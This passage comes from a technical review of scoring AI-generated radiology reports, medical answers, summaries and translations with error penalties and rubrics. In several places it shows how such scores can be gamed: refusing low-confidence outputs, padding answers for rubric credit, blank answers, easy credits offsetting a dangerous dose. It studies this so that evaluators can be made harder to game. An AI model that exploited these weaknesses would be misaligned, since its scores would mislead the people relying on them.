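One of the paper's examples is a scan to rule out a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The draft has three significant errors: it doesn't say that there was no clot, it says there is no fluid in the lungs when the reference reports some, and it adds a pneumonia. It also says that wear in the spine has worsened when it is stable, but this error isn't counted because the finding is routine. CRIMSON ignores normal findings, so it wouldn't count the failure to report that there was no clot, even though the scan was done to check for one.

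All errors above the threshold count equally, so missing a clot and missing a 7 mm gallbladder polyp each add 1. RadMatch separately reports how many critical and urgent findings a draft gets right, and an evaluator concerned with harm should look at those figures too.

The researchers, most of whom work for the company Raidium, compared their counts with radiologists' on four datasets. On ReXVal the tau was 0.79, close to the 0.81 between the experts themselves. On another chest X-ray dataset it was 0.52, which they describe as more than twice the best earlier metric's score. But Bologna and colleagues got 0.56 by simply counting the errors GREEN identified on what appear to be 148 of the same 208 cases. RadMatch's many steps may not explain its accuracy, because the same language model did about as well when the researchers just asked it for the number of significant errors. The steps let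 a hospital trace each penalty to a particular finding, though.

Three radiologists reviewed 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies and confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it identified. They saw each decision before forming their own judgment, which may have raised these figures.

### Where significant begins

Radiologists agree much more on whether something is an error than on whether it is significant. Corbière and colleagues built a dataset of 300 CT reports in which a language model had inserted up to seven errors each, all intended to be significant. Two radiologists read each report. The correlation between their error counts (tau) was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for significant ones. Of the errors they recorded, the radiologists rated just 29% as significant, although that total also includes unplanned errors.

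A metric can't be much more reliable than the judgments it is tested against. RadMatch's tau of 0.45 on significant errors is slightly above the experts' 0.40, but this mostly reflects how little the experts agreed. When radiologists reviewed its decisions, they agreed with 75 of its 100 significant ratings, lowered the other 25, and raised the ratings of only 10 other errors. CRIMSON's severity labels matched individual radiologists' labels for 75% to 82% of the errors that both had found. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, but under CRIMSON's weights, moving one level from actionable to urgent doubles the penalty.

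Severity labels also differ in meaning between schemes. In RadMatch, "critical" refers to the most urgent findings. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, use it for internal contradictions that destroy trust in a report, and use "significant" for errors that would change a clinical decision. By their definitions, a missed embolism is significant, and a report that contradicts itself about an old fracture could be critical. A rule that rejects any report with a critical error would therefore reject different reports under the two schemes. Lu and colleagues combine critical and significant errors when they calculate scores, so their results don't show whether judges can distinguish the two.

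Their tests show where language models draw the line between significant errors and harmless differences. Of 400 report pairs, half contained a significant error and half differed only in harmless ways. GPT-5.1 flagged 98.5% of the serious pairs but correctly passed only 42.5% of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better overall, flagging 91.5% and passing 84%. When the models first listed the differences and then graded them one at a time, GPT-5.1 passed 69.5% of the harmless pairs, but Claude's figure fell to 51%. The threshold depended on both the model and the prompt, so scores from different set-ups aren't interchangeable.

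### Missing findings that judges don't count

Judges that exaggerate the importance of small differences can still overlook omissions. Bologna and colleagues had GPT-4.1 add one to three false findings to radiology reports or remove one to three real ones. The judges found most of the false findings, but every judge undercounted the missing ones when there was more than one. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the correlation (tau) between the reported and true numbers was 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and about 0.75 for missing ones.

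On real drafts, most judges overestimated the number of significant errors when radiologists had found fewer than six, and underestimated it when radiologists had found more. These judges may still rank drafts correctly, but a rule such as "reject any draft with more than eight errors" would accept drafts it should reject, because the judges undercount errors in bad drafts.

Counting every error equally also ignores how easily a reader could catch each one. Corbière and colleagues compared AI-written reports with a fixed template that describes every patient as normal. In 38 of 41 tests on CT scans, the model's reports had significantly more errors than the template. One model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 86% of the patients whose reference report described a prostate. All the template's significant errors are omissions. But its lower error count doesn't make it safer, because a radiologist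 would immediately notice a hysterectomy reported for a man, while a reassuring report might discourage a second look at a small tumour.

### Rare severe errors

The mean harm of 0.57 for emergency summaries is low, but the errors it averages include an invented stroke. Three errors in 100 summaries were graded 4 or higher. At that rate, a department that discharges 200 patients a day would see about six such errors daily, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.5 per 100 summaries.

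Average quality scores hide failures in the same way. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital scored 292 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the model and the physicians, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's. Nine of the model's summaries were rejected as untrustworthy.

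Comparing rates of rare errors takes far more documents than comparing average quality. In the ward-round study, 0.8% of the physicians' records and 3.1% of DeepSeek's had a harm score of at least 4. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, a study would need roughly 550 records from each, about twice as many as the ward-round study had. Smaller studies can still report the share of documents with at least one severe error, along with its margin of error, and describe every such case. A hospital could then see that one severe error came from a gap in the notes and another from a missing eye-pressure reading, and that the two need different remedies.

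## Deducting for errors or crediting strengths

Most of the scores so far start from a perfect mark and take points off, which favours texts that say very little. The one-sentence summary "The bridge will close on 3 March" contains no errors, so if annotators record only errors of commission, its penalty total is 0, the same as for a blank page. Summary B's total is 1 and Summary A's is 7 (with the wrong date counted once).

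FActScore has the same weakness, because it measures the share of a text's claims that a source supports and excludes biographies that a model refuses to write. A model could raise its score by making only high-confidence claims and refusing to write biographies where its confidence is low.

Penalizing omissions fixes this if evaluators have agreed on what the text should contain. Deduction therefore works well for translations, where the source text determines the content. It also lets annotators mark any mistake they find, including one nobody anticipated. If a scheme credits a fixed list of strengths, an unanticipated error may not lower the score.

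Giving credit for every good point favors longer texts, because they have more chances to make one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the length of answers with the criteria they met, using 500 prompts at eight stages of a model's training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no relation to meeting the criteria that require something to be absent. Some of the extra length may have been useful, but each added claim could also be wrong.

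### Combining precision and recall

One compromise is to measure both how much of a text is true and how much it covers. F1@K does this by counting atomic claims. If S claims are supported and N are not, then

precision = S / (S + N)

recall = the smaller of S / K and 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the score is 0 if S is 0. K is the number of supported claims that evaluators consider enough. A blank page gets 0, and true claims beyond K add nothing to recall, so there is little to gain from going on.

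The choice of K can decide the winner. Suppose A makes 20 claims, of which 18 are supported, and B makes 10, all supported. If K is 10, A scores 0.95 and B scores 1. If K is 20, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.67. B wins for any K up to 11, and A wins for any larger K. F1@K also treats all supported claims alike, so a summary could reach K with trivia and never mention the ambulances. Measuring recall against a checklist of key points avoids this.

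Translation exams are more cautious about rewarding merit. In the American Translators Association's certification exam, for example, graders can give back a few quality points for exceptionally good solutions. In general terms,

net penalty = penalty total − the smaller of q and the cap

where q is the number of quality points earned. With a cap of 3, A's 7 penalty points could fall to 4 at best, so A would still lose to B. With major errors at 5 points, no amount of elegance could cancel one.

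### What a covered point is worth

Evaluators can also give v points for each key point a summary covers and deduct the penalties for errors of commission. Summary A covers seven of the eight key points and Summary B covers six, so A scores 7v − 7 and B scores 6v − 1.

| Value of a covered point | Summary A | Summary B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | B |
| 6 | 35 | 35 | Tie |
| 10 | 63 | 59 | A |

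A minor error deducts 1 point, so summary A overtakes summary B only if a covered point is worth more than six minor errors. If the wrong date counts twice, a covered point has to be worth more than eleven minor errors. If A gets no credit for the closing date because it's wrong, both summaries cover six points and A can't win, however much a covered point is worth.

The only key point that A covers and B doesn't is the reason for the closure. The residents' annotator graded its omission as minor, which is worth 1 point, so a value above 6 would contradict that grade. For the councillor, the cracked girders are worth 5 points and the wrong date is only a minor error. A then loses 3 points for errors and B loses 1, but the 5 points for the girders put A ahead.

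When the list of key points is fixed, crediting summaries for the points they cover ranks them the same way as deducting for the points they leave out. With eight points worth v each, adding v for each covered point gives the same score as starting from 8v and subtracting v for each missing one.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, which Arora and others at OpenAI released in 2025, combines credits and deductions. The model being tested answers the last message in each of 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for judging the answers. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the work took 11 months.

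Each conversation has its own rubric. A criterion is worth 1 to 10 points if it describes something wanted, and −1 to −10 if it describes something to avoid. Each criterion also belongs to one of five groups: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, but some recur across conversations because physicians agreed they were important.

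*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 of these criteria to grade the AI-written answers that Google shows above its search results. About 70% described content to include and 30% content to avoid. The median answer had 12 criteria.

A language model decides separately whether an answer meets each criterion. The score is then

score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

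An answer meets a negative criterion when it has the fault that the criterion describes. This lowers the numerator of the score but not the denominator. The score can't exceed 1, but it can fall below 0.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from a test of their own company's medical assistant. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and that the patient's blood pressure is dropping. The assistant's answer earned these points:

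| Criterion | Points available | Points given |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. A blank answer would get −10 out of 25, or −0.4, because the physicians had made failure to call for help a negative criterion. This failure counts twice, since the answer loses 10 points and also fails to earn 10.

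Dividing by the positive points makes scores comparable across conversations, but it also makes a mistake count for less when the physicians listed more good things to reward. A dangerous statement that loses 10 points lowers the score by 0.4 when the rubric offers 25 positive points, and by only 0.1 when it offers 100.

As with the floor on translation scores, it matters whether negative scores become zero before or after averaging. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* describes the official method as averaging the scores of all conversations first. Ravichandran and colleagues describe a version that raises each negative score to 0 before averaging, so a harmful answer scores the same as a useless one.

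### Putting a price on length

HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark, subtracts points for long answers:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

With c at 0.0000294, an extra thousand characters lowers the score by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The penalty has to be small enough that adding useful detail still raises the score. *MDIA* (2026), which tested a medical system on 525 of the benchmark's tasks, reports an average score of 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. The shortest answers left out details that the rubrics required.

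Adjusting for length can change which model scores higher. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the formula to HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, with a higher c of 0.0000784. After the adjustment, the medical model KMed-31B scores 25.25 and GPT-5.6-sol scores 41.21. Their answers averaged about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, respectively. Undoing the adjustment with those average lengths puts KMed-31B ahead, at roughly 42 to 39.

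Penalizing length also restores some of the reward for saying nothing. At the higher c, a blank answer that met no criteria, positive or negative, would gain almost 16 points for being short. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) rewards answers that are shorter than typical, but it limits one form of this problem by keeping any answer with a safety-critical error at zero, however short it is.

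### Rubrics as Rewards

Physicians can't write a rubric for every question used in training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write them from reference answers, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each in one of four categories:

| Category | Purpose | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | A critical fact or safety check | 1.0 |
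| Important | Key reasoning or completeness | 0.7 |
| Optional | Helpful style or extra depth | 0.3 |
| Pitfall | A common mistake to avoid | 0.9 |

In the explicit version of the method, a judging model answers yes or no for each criterion, and

reward = weights of the criteria met / sum of all weights

Pitfall criteria have a positive weight here because they are worded as something to achieve, such as "The response avoids misinformation". Avoiding a mistake therefore earns credit, which it doesn't in HealthBench. If a rubric has one criterion from each category, a blank answer avoids the pitfall and scores 0.9 out of 2.9, or 0.31.

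In the implicit version, which did best overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a small model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on ratings from a judge without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to interpret but hard to tune. However, the implicit version doesn't show how the judge weighed one criterion against another.

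The categories themselves added little, and covering more criteria seems to have helped more than weighting them. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained with full rubrics scored 37.2%, as did one trained without the pitfall criteria. The score was 38.8% without category labels and 34.9% with only the essential criteria.

The researchers suggest that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes matter. The wording of the pitfalls may also have contributed. Their published instructions ask for pitfalls that begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and have negative weights. If any pitfall kept that wording when its weight became positive, the judge would have rewarded the mistake.

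### When easy credits cancel a serious failure

Adding up scores across criteria lets easy successes offset a serious failure. If the assistant in the haemophilia case had also stated a dose of clotting factor, its score would have risen from −0.12 to 0.2, even though it still wouldn't have told anyone to call for help.

*Rubrics as Rewards* includes a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents for full correction, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting too fast is dangerous. An answer that recommends all 780 could still earn credit for the formula (1.0), the patient's data (0.7), the meaning of the test result (0.3) and a warning about overcorrection (0.9). It would then score 2.9 out of 5.3, or 0.55, despite recommending about five times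 the reference dose.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, prevent this with a gate. They train models to answer questions about images, and divide the criteria into essential and additional ones. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 1, and the weighted sum becomes the reward only if the answer passes the gate. The reward is zero if

- any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or
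- two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1.

Additional criteria can then separate good answers from one another, but they can't raise the score of a bad one. If the council's evaluators made the closing date essential, A would get zero however many other points it covered.

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) also covers questions about images, but uses a veto instead. An answer earns partial credit for meeting positive criteria and more for a correct final answer, but loses both if it contains a confirmed pitfall, such as describing an object that isn't in the picture. Avoiding pitfalls earns nothing, so a blank answer gets no credit. It would still pass the veto, though it would fail a gate on essential content, so a rubric that has to prevent both dangerous statements and dangerous omissions needs a veto and a gate.

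Gates and vetoes discard information. PhysicianBench, one of five medical benchmarks used to compare models in *InclusionMed* (2026), passes a case only if every checkpoint passes, so a near miss counts as a failure. In training, if every response to a prompt gets zero, the algorithm has no basis for making some more probable than others. One wrong "no" from the judge can also erase an otherwise good answer's reward, so gates are safest for criteria that a judge can check reliably.

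### Criteria that depend on one another

Sometimes a credit makes sense only if another criterion is met. A summary shouldn't get full credit for calculating the reopening date if it started from the wrong closing date. Penalties can be conditional too. An answer that gives no medical advice shouldn't lose points for omitting a warning about the limits of such advice. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "false credit propagation" for including a credit or penalty in a score when its condition isn't met.

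Their method, GEAR, links each criterion to the ones it depends on. A language model draws the links once per rubric, before any answers are scored. The judge then estimates the probability p that an answer meets each criterion, and GEAR lowers this estimate when a condition probably fails. For a criterion with one condition,

adjusted probability = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

where q is the adjusted probability that the condition holds, and λ is the share of the credit that survives if it doesn't. By default λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 when the criterion applies only if the condition holds. With several conditions, GEAR multiplies p by one such factor for each. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

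Suppose the judge is 90% sure that a summary calculates a reopening date, but only 10% sure that its closing date is right. If a correct closing date is a strong prerequisite, the credit for the reopening date falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. A strict rule would reduce it to 0.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each way of adding up the criteria and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

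| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict rule: no credit if a condition fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict rule did worse than ignoring dependencies. The researchers think this is because it discards valid credit when the judge is wrong about a condition. The result is a reason to be cautious about gates in general, although this test removed credit from individual criteria rather than setting whole answers to zero.

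Much of the benefit doesn't require GEAR. When the researchers wrote each condition into the criterion and used a plain sum, the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half the way to GEAR's 73.3. Evaluators could do the same by changing "calculates the reopening date" to "calculates the reopening date from the correct closing date".

The links also need checking. Two annotators reviewed 180 of them and found 91.7% valid, but didn't look for missing links. Random links lowered the score on the medical benchmark to slightly below that of a plain sum.

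### Equal weights, unequal contributions

Even independent criteria with equal weights can affect a text's overall score unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give each criterion a continuous score instead of a yes or no. The score is the logarithm of the judge's probability for "Yes" minus the logarithm of its probability for "No". A judge is more decisive about some criteria than others, and for those criteria there is a larger gap between its average score for texts that meet the criterion and its average score for texts that don't. The paper calls this gap the criterion's reward gain.

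Suppose three criteria have the same weight, but a judge gives 10 or −10 for "states the closing date" and only 2 or −2 each for "is easy to follow" and "says whom to contact". A summary that meets only the first criterion gets 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. A summary that meets only the other two gets −10 + 2 + 2 = −6, which is 12 points lower even though it meets more criteria.

Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it, even with correct labels for every criterion, which evaluators wouldn't normally have. With Mistral-7B as the judge on one dataset, the share of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%. A criterion has a small gain when the judge can barely tell good texts from bad ones, so increasing the spread of its scores to match the others also amplifies the judge's random errors.

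Clipping worked better. For each group of answers, the method finds a typical low score and a typical high score, and moves any score outside that range to the nearest end. This prevents any single criterion from dominating, while keeping the differences between scores within the range. Clipping raised the share of perfect rankings from 75.30% to 77.22%. Switching to a larger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, raised it to 84.89% without clipping, so the quality of the judge mattered more. In one test with the larger judge, clipped scores did slightly worse than the original ones.

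Yes-or-no judgments, as in HealthBench, prevent extreme scores but create many ties. With Mistral-7B, they produced a fully correct ranking for only 31.41% of the groups. They also don't remove the imbalance, because a judge makes more mistakes on some criteria than on others.

These tests define the best answer as the one that meets the most criteria, so they treat all criteria as equally important. When importance differs, a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its reward gain. A safety criterion with a weight of 10 and a gain of 2 has the same influence as a style criterion with a weight of 1 and a gain of 20. Evaluators can estimate the gains by having people label a small sample of answers, then check whether the judge gives the safety criterion the influence they intended.

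## Evaluators that output typed errors with penalties

A model that annotates errors has to find them itself, whereas a judge that applies a rubric answers questions written in advance. The metrics GREEN, CRIMSON and RadMatch annotate errors in radiology reports, but most of the research on error annotation concerns translation.

### From a prompt to a penalty total

The evaluator receives the text, a list of error types with definitions, and definitions of the severity levels. It usually gets the source too, and some evaluators also need a reference text. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, had models return their errors in JSON, a format that programs can read. Each entry contained a reason, the words in question and a category, in that order, so that the model wrote its reason before choosing a category. With a severity level added, a list for Summary A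 might begin like this:

| Reason | Text | Type | Severity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report gives 3 March | "will close on 13 March" | Wrong fact | Major |
| Clumsy but clear | "in respect of the matter of lorries" | Awkward phrase | Minor |
| The summary never mentions the ambulance diversion | The sentence about it in the report | Omission | Major |

A program then looks up the severity weights and adds them, which gives 11 points for these three entries. It also has to find each quoted passage in the text. Models can give the position as a number, but Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) found in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* that at least 80% of these positions didn't match the quoted words. They searched for the quoted words instead and took the first match. If a model quoted only "13 March" for both of A's wrong dates, this method would put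 both errors in the first sentence.

Some evaluators also let the model set the penalty. *TIGERScore* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to deduct between 0.5 and 5 points for each error. This allows finer distinctions than two or three severity levels. But users who want different weights can't recalculate the total from severity levels, and a penalty of 3.5 points is hard to check when 3.5 has no definition.

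### Training on artificial errors

Human error annotations are expensive, so researchers first tried generating errors artificially. For SEScore, *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Xu, Tuan and colleagues, 2022) added errors to 120,000 English and 120,000 German sentences by making up to five edits to each. Each edit inserted, deleted or replaced a few words, or swapped two. Edits couldn't overlap, so a later one never overwrote an earlier one.

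A second model graded each edit by entailment, meaning whether one sentence follows from another. If the original and edited versions of the sentence each entailed the other with a probability of at least 0.9, the penalty was 1 point; otherwise, it was 5. The researchers then trained a model to predict the total penalty from the original and the damaged sentence.

The entailment test takes little compute, but it probably grades most omissions as major, even trivial ones. If an edit deletes "steel" from "cracks in two steel girders", the shorter phrase does not entail the original, so the test deducts 5 points.

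SEScore's Kendall's tau with human scores averaged 0.195 over four sets of translations. The best earlier metric that used no human ratings averaged 0.154, and COMET, which did use them, averaged 0.189. But SEScore returns only a number, so a user can't see which errors it deducted points for.

*INSTRUCTSCORE* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents an evaluator that lists the errors in a text. To create training data, the researchers gave GPT-4 a correct sentence and specified how many errors to add, of which types and severity levels. GPT-4 wrote the faulty version and explained each error. It also reworded the correct sentence to serve as the reference, so that the evaluator couldn't find errors just by looking for changed words. The researchers then trained LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to write the error list from the reference and the faulty text. Each major error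 subtracts 5 points and each minor error subtracts 1, with at most five errors per sentence.

GPT-4 didn't always make the error it was asked for, so the evaluator was trained on some incorrect labels. In the paper's example, GPT-4 was asked for a major grammar error but changed "overwhelming the reader" to "making the reader bored" and explained that this altered the meaning, which is a content error.

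Xu and colleagues sorted the trained model's own mistakes into ten kinds. Six affect one field of an entry, such as a severity level that is too high, and four invalidate the whole entry, such as reporting an error where there is none. The researchers had the model write several error lists for the same real translation, used GPT-4 to check what share of the fields in each list were correct, and trained the model further on the best list. This raised human ratings of its output by 13.7%.

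TIGERScore applied the idea to more tasks and needs no reference text. Its training data has about 42,000 examples from 23 datasets, covering summaries, translations, long answers, maths problems and other tasks. Most of the faulty texts came from more than 50 real systems, and GPT-4 wrote the error lists. Jiang and colleagues discarded roughly half of these lists, for example because they quoted words that weren't in the text. They trained two versions of Llama 2 on the rest and compared the larger one with other evaluators, using Kendall's tau.

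| Task | InstructScore | TIGERScore | GPT-4 with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Text written from data | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Summaries | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Long answers | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Maths problems | −0.04 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

InstructScore did best on translation and lost most of its accuracy on long answers and maths. TIGERScore lost less accuracy, but its result of 0.33 on long answers is weak evidence, because it was compared with scores from GPT-4, which also wrote TIGERScore's training data. The result therefore partly measures how well TIGERScore imitates GPT-4.

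### Prompts and human annotations

*The Devil is in the Errors* introduced AutoMQM, which requires no training. It prompts a large model with a few translations and their human error annotations, then has the model list the major and minor errors in a new translation. A program deducts 5 points for each major error and 1 point for each minor error.

When the same models were asked directly for a score from 0 to 100, they nearly always gave one of a few values, such as 50, 90 or 95. When the prompt contained an example that scored 79, a model that had never given 79 before began to give it constantly. When the models listed errors instead, their scores were distributed much more like those of human annotators. For the larger of two PaLM-2 models, listing errors raised the Pearson correlation with human scores from 0.40 to 0.43 for English to German and from 0.35 to 0.44 for Chinese to English.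 A metric trained on human ratings still did better, at 0.55 and 0.58. For the smaller model, the benefit of listing errors was unclear.

AutoMQM found more than half of the words in major errors, but it also marked too much. Its spans averaged about five words, compared with about two for human annotators.

xCOMET (Guerreiro and others, 2024) learned from human MQM annotations and predicts both error spans and an overall score. Researchers have since used its severity labels to train translation models. Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, tested its largest version on English-to-Russian translations. It found 18% of the errors that experts had marked, and 36% of its own marks matched an expert's. Yet it picked the better of two translations 58% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.4 did with an older error-listing prompt. An evaluator can therefore rank translations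 as well as another while being worse at finding their errors.

### Models compared with people

People also disagree about errors, so the usual test is whether a model agrees with a person as well as a second person does. Almaghout and colleagues took translations that people had annotated in three separate rounds and compared the rounds with one another and with the annotations of four models. The table gives the F1 scores.

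| Errors | Person with person | Model with person |
|---|---|---|
| All, whatever the type or severity | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Major | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 |

The best of the four models nearly matched people on major errors, but all four were far behind on minor ones. The gap on minor errors matters most when comparing good systems, because they differ mainly in minor errors. However, the four models weren't the strongest available in 2026, and two ran with reasoning switched off.

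Popov and colleagues got better results with stronger models and a different prompt. They compared every annotator with the same two experts.

| Annotator | Errors found | Marks that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third expert | 47% | 44% | 0.46 |
| Fluent speakers without training in translation | 32% | 46% | 0.38 |
| Annotators from the WMT conference | 12% | 62% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4, older prompt | 25% | 43% | 0.31 |
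| GPT-5.4, new prompt | 52% | 46% | 0.49 |
| Three models combined | 60% | 46% | 0.52 |

Whether a model annotates as well as a person depends on the person. GPT-5.4 with the older prompt did better than the WMT annotators but worse than all the other human annotators. In the combined method, Claude, GPT and Gemini models each write a list of errors, and Claude merges the three lists. Annotating 10,000 translated segments costs about $1,720 with this method, $85 with GPT-5.4 alone, and about $48,900 for one pass by a professional expert.

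The new prompt has short instructions and two examples whose annotations several experts had agreed on. In tests with GPT-5.2, examples annotated for WMT gave a lower F1 (0.37) than no examples (0.39). This may explain why Kasner and colleagues and Almaghout and colleagues found no reliable benefit from examples. But the agreed examples followed the same annotation rules as the experts in the comparison, so part of the gain may come from learning those rules. GPT-5.4 also annotated English-to-Italian translations from another collection, and people had marked only 12% of the errors it reported. Popov and colleagues think the people marked too few errors, but the model could also have marked too many, and the figures don't show which happened.

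Someone has to check the extra marks to find out, as Kasner and colleagues did for six models from 2025 or earlier. Without knowing which model had made a mark, they judged 49.5% of the models' marks fully correct, compared with 45.3% of the marks made by crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test. The comparison was slightly biased against the models because their sample included a harder task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles.

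The models' correct marks had only 24% overlap with the crowdworkers' marks, or 51% if the category didn't have to match, so models and people were finding different real errors. Low agreement with one person's list is therefore poor evidence that an evaluator reports false errors, and high agreement may only mean that both missed the same ones.

### Finding an error and grading it

An evaluator can find an error and still give it the wrong penalty. Popov and colleagues counted a serious error as found even if the model graded it as slight, and by that measure GPT-5.4 found 75% of the serious errors. They warn that both models and human experts substantially under-rated serious errors when the severity level also had to match, and that anyone using the levels for a gate needs to calibrate them separately.

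Suppose an evaluator finds both wrong dates in Summary A but grades them as minor. A's penalty total falls from 17 to 9, and its raw score rises from 91.5 to 95.5. Summary B scores 93, so it now loses when it should have won, even though the evaluator found every error.

Among twelve models with the new prompt, GPT-5.4 found more of the serious errors than any other, while Claude Opus 4.6 was most often right when it called an error serious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at picking the better translation, at 74.7%, close to the experts' 75.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 marked more than twice as many errors as the experts, and only 17% of its marks were right.

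The ranking of evaluators also depends on what counts as finding an error. Popov and colleagues give full credit when a model's span overlaps an expert's, but mention a stricter method that gives credit in proportion to the overlap. The choice reverses one result in Almaghout and colleagues' data. If any overlap counts as a match, GPT-OSS-120B beats Qwen3.5-397B by 0.44 to 0.39. With F1 based on the number of overlapping characters, Qwen wins by 0.35 to 0.31. Exact boundaries matter little for a penalty total, where each error has a fixed weight, but an editor needs them to see which words are wrong.

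### Long texts

Most of this evidence comes from short texts. Kasner and colleagues' crowdworkers annotated outputs that averaged 118 words, about the length of Summary B. Researchers have done less testing on long answers, mostly with reward models, which don't list errors.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of long responses to five kinds of request, from open questions to maths problems. In most of it, the reward model must prefer one good response to three worse ones. The best of more than 20 models succeeded 74.9% of the time overall. Language models had decided which response was better for everything except maths, so the benchmark partly measures agreement between models.

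In another test, researchers put a single false or unsafe statement at different positions in responses of different lengths and checked whether reward models detected it. Position affected accuracy both for models that write out their verdict and for classifiers, which return only a number. Length affected the models that write out their verdict much more than the classifiers. An evaluator that writes an error list resembles those models, so its results on short passages may not carry over to a ten-page report. Domhan and Zhu similarly found that language models mark too few errors in longer texts.

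If an evaluator overlooks errors near the end of long texts, it will mark fewer errors per hundred words towards the end, while human annotators won't. A falling rate alone doesn't prove that the evaluator is missing errors, because the later pages may contain fewer of them.

### Invented errors and mismatched explanations

An evaluator biased toward finding errors will report some even in a perfect text. Jiang and colleagues ran TIGERScore on reference texts, which they assumed to be free of errors. It gave a perfect score to 94.5% of the long answers, 48% of the summaries and only 21% of the translations. Some of the references may have had small faults, and most deductions for summaries and translations were under 2 points. But wrongly deducting even 1 point per summary could change the ranking of two good systems.

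Ordinary F1 gives no credit for correctly leaving a clean text unmarked. Kasner and colleagues therefore use a separate score for texts where at least one annotator found nothing:

S = 1 / (1 + n)

where n is the number of errors the other annotator marked. It is 1 when both found nothing, 0.5 when the other marked one error and 0.25 when the other marked three.

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric-as-Experts* that models shown more error subtypes caught more real errors in translations but also marked more correct words as wrong. To reduce these false alarms, they first use a small classifier to predict whether a translation has any errors. The model then annotates only the translations that may have errors, starting with a short list of subtypes and moving to a longer one if necessary. The researchers set the classifier so that it rarely lets a faulty translation through.

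An evaluator can label nearly every error minor, or nearly every error major. The penalty total is then little more than an error count. A table comparing the evaluator's severity grades with a person's grades for the same errors makes this problem visible. A correlation between total scores can hide it, because worse texts tend to have more errors anyway.

Some models ignore a severity rule even when it is explicit in the prompt. In Almaghout and colleagues' study, about 60% of a set of translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The instructions required a score of zero for the wrong variety, and human annotators followed them almost unanimously. The models gave these translations high scores because the meaning was accurate, so evaluators like these can't be trusted to apply a rule that sets the whole score to zero.

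Explanations can be wrong or fail to match the penalty. Experts who checked TIGERScore's explanations found problems with 164 of 459. The paper reports that 70.8% of its error lists were good overall, but this includes those rated 3 out of 5, and only 51% got a 4 or 5. Kasner and colleagues found cases where a model marked a passage as an error while explaining that it agreed with the data. This happened mostly with GPT-4o, although the model had to write the explanation first. If an explanation describes a harmless change and the penalty is 5 points, a reader can dispute it, but a program that only adds up the points will still count it.

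### Checks before using an evaluator

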